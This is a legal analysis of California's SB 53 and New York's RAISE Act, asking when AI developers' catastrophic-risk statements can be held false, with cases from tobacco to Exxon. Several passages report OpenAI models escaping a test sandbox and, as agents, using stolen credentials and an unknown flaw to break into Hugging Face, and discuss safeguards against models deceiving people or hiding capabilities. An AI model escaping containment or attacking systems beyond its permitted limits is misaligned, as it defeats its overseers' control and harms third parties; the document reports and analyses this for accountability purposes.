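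Only the Attorney General can sue. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The Act does not specify whether ten false sentences in one system card are one violation or ten. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is much less. If an honest assessment would delay a major release, a company could easily save more than $1 million by understating the risk. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter companies more than the penalty.

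The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty section covers only large ones. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so a false statement that carries no penalty under the Act might still be actionable under another law.

### What legislators took out

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The new bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then accepted a long series of changes to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, sets out amendments that would have strengthened the bill. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for 11 September, lists what Wiener had since given up to meet opponents' concerns.

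| | Draft of July 2025 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for a knowing violation that creates serious danger | $1 million, then $10 million for repeats | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for an unknowing violation that creates no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | $1 million, depending on severity |
| Exception for reasonable statements in good faith | None | Included |
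| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Public account of risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of assessments and results |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |

The September analysis correctly describes the change in penalties as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, but this makes the July draft sound tougher than it was. The $10 million maximum applied only to a company's second or later knowing and dangerous violation. The maximum stayed the same for a first violation of that kind and rose for less serious ones. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce complained that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes, but the final Act has no such period.

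The loss of audits probably matters more. An independent auditor would have had access to all the materials it reasonably needed and would have reported on whether the company had substantially followed its own protocol. The auditor would also have listed any rules too unclear for anyone to tell whether the company had complied. A summary would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days. The committee had argued in July that the public should not expect large developers to assess themselves without independent oversight, but it had put off the start until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors. The audits would therefore have done nothing about statements made in 2026. (Illinois has since taken up the idea in a law of its own.)

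Wiener also made a less conspicuous concession by dropping the requirement that developers explain their results. Under the July draft, a developer would have had to publish why its evidence led to its conclusion and what limitations its assessments had. It would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had received and any limits on what they could tell the public. Reviewers repeatedly find this information missing from system cards. Without it, critics often can't challenge the reasoning behind a risk judgement, only the conclusion.

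### New York's law and the problem of two records

The final version of New York's RAISE Act has much in common with California's SB 53. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the RAISE Act's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must release a transparency report, which can be a system card, with each model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York ban that the paper discusses covers materially false or misleading statements in connection with these filings to the state, whereas California's ban applies to any statement, public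 or private.

New York also reduced its penalties. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, she announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is therefore three times California's maximum per violation, although both sums are small for a large AI developer.

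Both states require confidential filings as well as public ones, so a developer now describes the same risks to different readers. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, call the resulting legal exposure "dual misrepresentation risk". If a company calls a risk low in its system card but describes serious doubts in its confidential summary, each document is evidence about the other. The summary could show that the card was misleading and that the company knew it.

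The main example is a lawsuit over statements by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise vehicle struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging, and investors sued. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan compared Cruise's public account with the regulatory record and found the gap large enough to let key claims proceed. It ruled that the investors had adequately alleged that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind, but it did not decide whether Cruise had committed fraud. The case was brought under securities law, but the same method of comparing public statements with other records would work equally well under SB 53.

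The court also found the executives' description of the cars as "fully driverless" too loose to support a legal claim, because investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat at the wheel. But it allowed a claim over their statement that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term that an engineering body defines in detail. AI developers also use technical labels, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" or Anthropic's CB-2. The companies define these labels themselves, but a court could still hold them to their published definitions.

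A mismatch between two filings does not prove that either is false. A confidential summary about internal use may describe a model running without its usual filters, while the system card describes the version customers get. For this reason, Anthropic gave different accounts of Mythos 5 without safeguards and of the filtered Fable 5, and both could be accurate. Anyone comparing the records would first have to check that they describe the same model with the same safeguards at the same time.

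California also presents a practical obstacle, because developers send their summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General is the one who can sue. SB 53 lets either office share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but its sharing provision does not mention the summaries. The Attorney General may be able to claim a need to know. The Act does not provide for routinely comparing the summaries with developers' public statements to catch discrepancies, and outside critics cannot make that comparison at all.

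Pao and colleagues sensibly advise companies to keep their public and confidential statements consistent. They also recommend plain, non-technical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. They note that courts often treat general claims about safety as puffery, or promotional talk too vague to be false. A company that closely followed the advice about plain language would publish less of the precise information that outsiders need. The duty to publish summaries limits how much of that information it can leave out of a system card, but not out of an interview or an advertisement.

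### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls it the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. OpenAI considered this necessary but not sufficient for the High label, which it applied as a precaution because it could not rule out the capability.

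The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) describes the case in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework requires certain safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

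OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. It remained confident that it had complied with SB 53.

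Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Encode had sponsored SB 53 and the Midas Project had supported it, so both had an interest in seeing the law enforced. Their objection still has some force, because a company that may settle the meaning of its rule in a document published with the model can choose the interpretation that the model satisfies.

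Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also seems to have applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It took precautions on cyber capability because it could not rule that ability out, but avoided them on autonomy because that ability had not been demonstrated. That may be allowed under the framework, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI took a precautionary approach throughout.

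The complaint raises separate questions under SB 53, and the good-faith exception helps OpenAI with only some of them. One is whether OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The exception covers statements, not conduct, so a sincere misreading would be no defence if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards. Another is whether OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance. The ambiguity helps OpenAI here, because a company that follows a plausible reading of an unclear rule can argue that its statement was honest and reasonable. A third possible question is whether the system card changed the framework or only explained it. If the change was material, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification.

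This dispute bears only indirectly on catastrophic misuse, because the safeguards in question are meant to stop a model from misbehaving by itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described measures against human attackers, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities, and the allegation was not that these were missing. But the same legal questions would arise if a company neglected a biological safeguard that its framework required.

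The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resurfaced in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) covered the reaction in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* and reported no enforcement action over the February complaint.

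Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the attackers clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. This is a fair question about the later models, but the attack does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because that was an older model.

Calvin and Johnston also thought that the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Johnston noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical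 report after completing a review. The first model it labelled Critical was Astra, in September. The attack was a loss of control, but the Critical threshold also governs OpenAI's protections against human misuse, so applying it late or reading it narrowly would affect protections against both.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise in one can now lead to a penalty. This covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though OpenAI chose its contents freely and Nolan's July article describes it as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement.

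### Rules that companies write for themselves

Johnston complained in February that SB 53 sets a very low floor, because a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, change it as needed and not violate it. The Midas complaint shows how loose wording can help a company. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A developer that makes no promise to halt work cannot break one, and a developer that promises to act "appropriately" takes on less legal risk than one that promises to halt at a precise test score.

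A company can also change a clear rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

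The reasoning is that if a rival is about to release an equally capable model, a pause by Anthropic would put the company behind and do little to keep the capability away from attackers. A promise to stop alone might even let less careful developers take the lead. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the pledge now lapses when outsiders would most want it to hold. In its 2025 letter supporting SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, Anthropic had already warned that without such a law, developers might have growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

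SB 53 does little to prevent this. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. A company could act on a new rule for up to 30 days before publishing it, although it would risk misleading people if it claimed during that time to be following the published version. The Act also does not stop a company from keeping its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. Breaking one of those promises would not in itself be a failure to comply with the framework the Act requires.

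The law does make such changes easier to see. The ban on false statements also covers a company's published justification for a change, because the justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed to have dropped a safeguard because new tests showed it was unnecessary, when its managers had dropped it to meet a launch date, the explanation could be illegal. The Attorney General would again need the internal records to prove it.

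## Can a court decide that a risk judgement was false?

A court can find a risk judgement false or misleading, but it usually does so by asking what the speaker knew and believed, without working out how large the risk was. SB 53's good-faith exception raises much the same question. Judges have already considered this question in cases about cigarettes, oil, aircraft and earthquakes, and those cases suggest which internal records would matter in a dispute over a system card.

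### Facts, opinions, predictions and sales talk

A factual statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believed. An opinion is harder to challenge, because it admits that the speaker might be wrong. The leading U.S. decision on this difference is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). The Court imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor had released a sharper one last month, her statement would be false even if she did not know about it. If she had said only that she believes her televisions have the highest resolution, her statement would still be true, because she does believe it.

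Courts treat a prediction much like an opinion. Someone who says "Attackers will not get past these filters" may be liable if she never believed it, but she has not lied just because an attacker later gets past them. Puffery, such as "our most responsible model yet", rarely supports a legal claim.

A developer can turn a statement of fact into an opinion by rewording it. "The model gives novices no uplift" sounds like a fact, while "we judge that the model gives novices no uplift" is an opinion. If this rewording gave complete protection, developers could put most of a system card beyond the reach of the law through careful drafting. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to give opinions complete protection, since a company can put "we believe" in front of nearly any conclusion.

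### When an opinion misleads

Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. It said in the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

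The Court held that an opinion does not break this law merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable for one in three situations:

- The speaker did not hold the opinion. Anyone who says "we believe" asserts at least one fact, namely the belief.
- The sentence contains a false fact. If the chief executive says her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology", there has to be such a technology.
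- The speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful misleads investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

But readers cannot expect every fact to support the opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company need not disclose those doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Courts must also consider the hedges around the statement and the customs of the industry. A plaintiff has to identify the particular facts that the company left out, which the Court called "no small task". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

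According to a footnote in the decision, section 11 does not make a company liable for an opinion that the speaker privately disbelieves but that happens to be correct. So proof that managers did not believe their own reassurance about risk might not be enough. The people suing might also have to show that the risk was higher than the company said, which is the hardest thing to prove for a rare catastrophe.

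Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with only part of the reasoning. He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgement of how much to investigate, so an expert who honestly thought the investigation was adequate has not misled anyone. The majority disagreed, but his objection is especially strong for AI developers, because there is no settled professional standard for how much testing a claim about uplift requires. A court would have to determine what readers expected of a practice only a few years old.

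*Omnicare* interprets only section 11 of the Securities Act. Federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to other securities-fraud claims, as the Ninth Circuit did in a 2017 case about Align Technology. Outside securities law, judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it. The majority did say that the same principles apply in the common law of misrepresentation, especially where the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. AI developers have such knowledge when they write system cards for the public. But common-law fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which section 11 does not, so a claim that would succeed against a registration statement could fail against a system card.

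### "We judge the risk of misuse to be low"

If a system card contained this sentence and a judge read it in the way *Omnicare* suggests, the answer would depend on what had happened inside the company.

Disagreement among staff would probably not be enough to make the sentence misleading, since readers know that specialists argue. The case depends on who disagreed and what the company did about it. If one engineer from another team objected and the biologists who ran the tests did not, the case is weak. If most of those biologists thought the risk was substantial and a manager overruled them to meet a launch date, the company resembles one that ignored its lawyers' advice, and the sentence is probably actionable.

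*A test was never run.* The clearest case for liability would be a card that said "based on our trials with human participants, we judge the risk of misuse to be low" when no such trials had taken place, because the sentence states a false fact. If the card said only "we judge the risk of misuse to be low", the people suing would have to show that readers expected the trials to have been run. A promise in a safety framework to run them, or a string of earlier cards reporting them, would be good evidence of that. A developer can protect itself by disclosing which tests it left out, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that its testing of Claude Haiku 5.5 was only automated.

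*The test was run but was weak.* This case is the hardest of the three to attack. If the card reports that ten people took part, readers can discount the result accordingly. If it leaves out the number, a critic could argue that "we judge" implied better evidence, but the developer would reply that small trials are normal in the field. The critic's case is much stronger if an internal message shows that the testers thought the trial could not support the conclusion, because the company then knew something about the basis of its opinion that readers did not.

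The wording also affects how much checking a reader may assume. A precise claim, such as "the model raises a novice's chance of success by less than 5%", suggests a more careful investigation than "low" does. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a company could avoid liability by disclosing the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative the opinion was. Anthropic went some way towards the second when it attached "significant uncertainty" to its finding about Mythos 5. Hedging is much easier for a developer than disclosure, so this rule may lead developers to word their claims more cautiously without disclosing much more evidence.

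The same reasoning applies to a developer that exaggerates a risk. A company that announced a grave risk that none of its scientists believed in would be misstating its own opinion, though investors or customers might find it harder to show that the warning caused them a loss.

### Tobacco: what the companies knew

The United States sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade bodies in 1999, alleging that they had deceived smokers for decades. The companies had denied that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that secondhand smoke is harmful. The government brought the case under a racketeering law and had to prove fraud, including intent. The trial began in 2004, lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. The court ruled against the companies in August 2006. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) upheld most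 of that ruling.

The court decided the case on the basis of internal papers. In 1963 the general counsel of one manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The industry's head of public relations warned a colleague that a court might find they were making false or misleading statements to sell cigarettes.

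The companies' defence on secondhand smoke was close to one an AI developer might use. They said they had expressed good-faith opinions on an open scientific question, since there was no consensus until the Surgeon General's 1986 report. The D.C. Circuit rejected this defence because what mattered was what the companies themselves knew. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist had reviewed a paper on how secondhand smoke damaged people's airways. He found little to criticise and noted that the paper could be very damaging to the industry. Scientific uncertainty therefore does not protect a speaker whose own research has already answered the question.

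The companies also argued that "addiction" was an ambiguous word and that they had kept to an older, narrower definition. The court rejected this too, because the companies had used the word as part of an effort to make quitting sound easy. A developer that published a narrow definition of "significant uplift" would be in a better position than one that relied on a private definition.

Deciding whose knowledge counted was harder. The judges doubted that a court could find an intent to deceive by adding together what different employees knew. They looked for particular people who had made or approved a statement while knowing it was false, or without caring whether it was true. A court could infer that state of mind when a company had established something through research and accepted it in memoranda, and a senior executive had then publicly denied it. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer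 contradicted the specialists' reports, a court would know whose state of mind to examine.

The government won no money, because the D.C. Circuit ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not let the government take the companies' past profits. The main result was a set of orders about the companies' future conduct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals in June 2010, eleven years after the suit began, according to the case history printed with the D.C. Circuit opinion.

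### Boeing: misleading a regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the Federal Aviation Administration about changes to MCAS, a flight-control system. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), Boeing admitted responsibility the day it was charged, in an agreement that postponed prosecution.

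The admission did not lead to a conviction. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper anti-fraud programme. A judge then rejected a plea deal. Fortune (2025) reports that the delay helped Boeing, because prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea after six months of renegotiation under a new administration. PBS's *Boeing won't face criminal charge over 737 Max crashes that killed hundreds* (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures.

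The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the victims' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge and held that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. More than five years after the charge, no jury had heard the evidence against the company.

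The allegation was about a fact, what a particular system did, so the case is a limited guide to how a court would treat a judgement that a risk was low. It is a better guide to how a court would treat false test results in a confidential filing. It also shows how much depends on the prosecutor when only the government can bring a case, as under SB 53.

### Exxon: two sets of numbers

New York's Attorney General accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for climate risk. Exxon had said publicly that it assumed a "proxy cost" of carbon that would reach about $80 a ton in richer countries by 2040, but its planners used lower figures for the emissions costs of some projects, including some in Alberta. White & Case (2019) note that the state's main anti-fraud law, the Martin Act, does not require proof of intent, so the Attorney General had an easier task than the government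 had in the tobacco case.

She lost anyway. Exxon explained that the proxy cost estimated how much future climate policies would reduce demand for oil, while the lower figures estimated what a particular project would pay for its own emissions. Alberta, for example, taxed only part of a project's emissions. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, the trial judge, Ostrager (2019), accepted this explanation, although some employees had used the terms loosely in internal documents.

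He also found that the alleged misstatements were not material. No investor testified to having been misled. The one market analyst whose evidence the state presented had read the two main reports about a year after they came out and did not recall learning anything new. The judge thought no reasonable investor would have given much weight to speculative costs decades away. A filing from a separate federal appeal involving Exxon, published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2020), argues that he wrongly considered only decisions to buy or sell shares, when investors make other decisions too.

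The investigation began in 2015, the state sued in October 2018, and the court ruled in December 2019. Exxon did not dispute that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, so the case did not depend on uncertain science.

Developers also talk about risks that may be years away, so they could try the same argument about materiality. It would work better for a forecast about AI in 2035 than for a system card that describes a model on sale today. Under SB 53, a court would also have to decide whose decisions count when it assesses materiality, because governments and customers, as well as investors, read system cards.

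### L'Aquila: experts who reassured the public

In early 2009 a long series of small tremors alarmed people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. An expert panel that advised the government met there on 31 March. In a television interview around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, said there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

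Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that the group had assessed the risk superficially and falsely reassured residents, some of whom would otherwise have spent the night outside. The prosecutors did not claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven men and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in November 2015.

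Many scientists condemned the original verdict as a punishment for failing to foresee what no one could have foreseen. In the end, the scientists on trial, who had discussed an uncertain danger, were cleared. Only the official's conviction stood, because he had told the public something more comforting than the science supported. Italian manslaughter law can punish carelessness, so prosecutors did not need to show that he was lying. An American court would not treat the case as a precedent, but an AI developer could easily create a similar gap by publishing a 300-page system card with hedged technical discussion and a launch post that summarises it confidently.

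### Do internal documents decide the outcome?

The tobacco case supports the view that such cases succeed when internal documents contradict public statements. The Boeing case supports it less clearly, because the company admitted the conduct but prosecutors later dropped the charge. Neither case shows that such cases fail when the science was merely uncertain.

In the Exxon case, the state had internal documents with numbers that differed from the public ones. It still lost, because the judge thought the numbers measured different things and that investors did not care about them. A critic comparing a system card with a confidential memo would face the same difficulty if the two described different versions of a model.

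The second half of the rule also needs a qualification. Uncertainty helped the L'Aquila scientists, but it did not help the tobacco companies, which knew more than they admitted, or the official who didn't mention it. A more accurate rule is that a case is strong when records show that a particular person had good reason to doubt a specific statement but still made it to people for whom it mattered. All four cases are consistent with this rule, but they are famous cases under different laws, so we cannot infer from them how often such claims succeed.

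Courts would also have fewer internal records to work with in AI cases. The tobacco companies left decades of research and correspondence about a product that barely changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a developer may have only weeks of internal discussion about any one model, and the messages from those weeks would matter more as evidence.

### Rival experts

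Each side in such a case would hire experts, and they would disagree. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, then decides whom to believe. In an ordinary civil case, the party suing has to show that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

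Judges often test whether an expert's work supports the point at issue, so they can avoid settling the science. One of the state's experts in the Exxon case put the higher carbon cost into 27 of the company's internal models. Under questioning, he admitted that he did not understand some of them and did not know whether senior managers had ever seen them. Justice Ostrager found the analysis fundamentally flawed. An expert who re-ran a developer's uplift tests with different settings could similarly expect to be asked whether the company had relied on those tests.

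The defendant's own staff can be more persuasive than any hired expert. In the tobacco case, a scientist who had worked at Philip Morris for 18 years testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking did not cause disease. Once a trial court has chosen between two reasonable views of the evidence, an appeal court rarely overturns that choice.

American courts disagree about whether a conflict between experts can itself show that a professional judgement was false. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit considered claims that the hospice company AseraCare had billed the government for patients who were not terminally ill. It held that a reasonable disagreement between doctors was not enough. The Third Circuit took the opposite view in a 2020 case against another hospice provider and let such a disagreement go to a jury.

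The difference could decide a case about uplift. If a court accepted the 85.5% probability of some uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated from their laboratory trial, the people suing could show that some uplift was more likely than not. But that would not show that a developer who read the same data and judged the uplift negligible was dishonest or unreasonable.

### When the catastrophe has not happened

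A statement that a risk is low says little about what will happen in any one year. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of $n$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If the risk of an attack is 1% a year, the probability of three years without one is about 97%. If the risk is 10% a year, which few people would call low, the probability is still about 73%. Three years without an attack would therefore do little to show whether a developer's description of the risk as "low" was accurate. An attack would be stronger evidence, but unlikely events do happen, and a court would still have to ask what the developer knew beforehand.

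Someone who sues for compensation normally has to prove a loss and show that the false statement caused it, and before an attack there are no victims who could do this. Investors might claim that the truth would have lowered the share price, but the state tried to show this in the Exxon case and failed. Its expert relied on three news events, and only one of them, a report of a separate investigation in California, was followed by a statistically significant fall in the price. Ostrager added that even if the state had won on the other issues, he would have found that it had not proved damages.

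Victims of an actual attack would have an obvious loss but would struggle to show that a sentence in a system card caused it. The attacker may never have read the card, so the victims would have to argue that an accurate card would have led the developer, its customers or a government to restrict the model, and that the restriction would have stopped the attack. The developer would answer that the attacker could have used another model. The L'Aquila prosecutors had a simpler causal link to prove, that a reassurance had led families to stay indoors, and even that was contested.

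A public authority can avoid much of this when the law punishes the statement itself. The US government had to prove that the subject of a false claim would matter to a reasonable buyer, but not that any particular smoker had bought cigarettes because of the claim. To get orders about the tobacco companies' future conduct, it also had to show that they were reasonably likely to break the law again. The court found that most of them were, partly because they were still making misleading statements at the time of the trial. An AI developer that publishes a new risk assessment every few months could face the same argument if it kept repeating a claim that its own records contradicted.

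## Can consumer-protection and nuisance law reach safety claims?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) allows a public prosecutor to sue over a misleading business statement without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Both are hard to prove when the statement concerns a catastrophe that has not happened. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used the UCL and the law of public nuisance against OpenAI. Public nuisance law lets a court stop an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Bonta's case concerns OpenAI's control of its models during testing, but much of the same law would apply to an assurance that a model's safeguards prevent bioterrorists from using it.

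### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law's language as deliberately "broad, sweeping", so that it covers new forms of deception as well as obvious ones.

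Under the UCL, an unlawful practice is one that breaks another law. A plaintiff can usually rely on that other law even if it gives private people no right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled this out. A breach of SB 53 could therefore also breach the UCL. SB 53 has no penalties for smaller frontier developers, but the UCL has its own, which might fill that gap.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice can be unfair without breaking any particular law. Some California judges weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy already written into statute. This part of the law matters most when a company has kept quiet. A developer that saw its model's biological safeguards fail, and released the model without saying anything about them, may have deceived nobody, but a judge could still find the release unfair.

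A statement can be "fraudulent" under the UCL without the intent that ordinary fraud requires. Courts ask whether members of the public are likely to be deceived, which means that a significant share of reasonable people in the audience the company addressed would be misled. Even a literally true statement can meet this standard. Because the test depends on the audience, the same conclusion could be acceptable in a system card for specialists but deceptive in a launch post for the public.

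The UCL also has no general exception for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer reports in good faith, and after reasonable checks, that a filter was running when it was not. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect the developer, but the statement could still be deceptive under the UCL. Risk judgements remain harder to challenge under either law.

### Do customers care about bioweapons?

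A deceptive statement must also matter to the people who receive it, which makes consumer law hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Most subscribers probably choose a chatbot for its price and quality, and the victims of a biological attack may never have bought anything from the developer.

In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that buyers could sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." even though the locks worked, because some people choose products by where they are made. By the same reasoning, some customers might prefer a developer that tests its models carefully, and a false claim about that testing would matter to them. A prosecutor would still want evidence that such customers exist, and could look first to businesses and government agencies that ask about safety before they buy.

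Consumer-protection law can also reach statements that are not conventional advertisements. Nike answered criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, and the activist Marc Kasky sued, alleging that they contained false claims. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The parties settled in 2003 before any court decided whether the statements were false. A system card published with a product on sale looks at least as commercial as Nike's letters, while a chief executive's essay on the future of humanity looks less commercial.

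### Who may sue

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can bring UCL cases on behalf of the public. Only they can obtain civil penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation.

Since California's voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. Kasky claimed no loss of his own, so he could not bring his case today. Someone who alleges deception must normally also have relied on the statement. A subscriber who chose ChatGPT because of a safety assurance might qualify, but a worried member of the public would not. A private plaintiff who wins can get a court order and restitution (the return of money the company took), but not damages.

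### What public nuisance adds

Public nuisance law addresses dangerous conduct, so a plaintiff need not prove that anyone made a false statement. In California, the nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Interference is usually unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. A court can order the defendant to stop, or to pay for removing the danger, before everyone at risk has been hurt.

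Statements can still decide a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The companies could not have been liable merely for making lead paint. They settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. A developer would be in a similar position if it advertised a model as safe while its own tests showed that the model helped people make weapons.

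Judges elsewhere have refused to go that far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products. A nuisance claim about AI could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another on the same facts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face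 Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the state's figures of about 700 agents and two and a half days.

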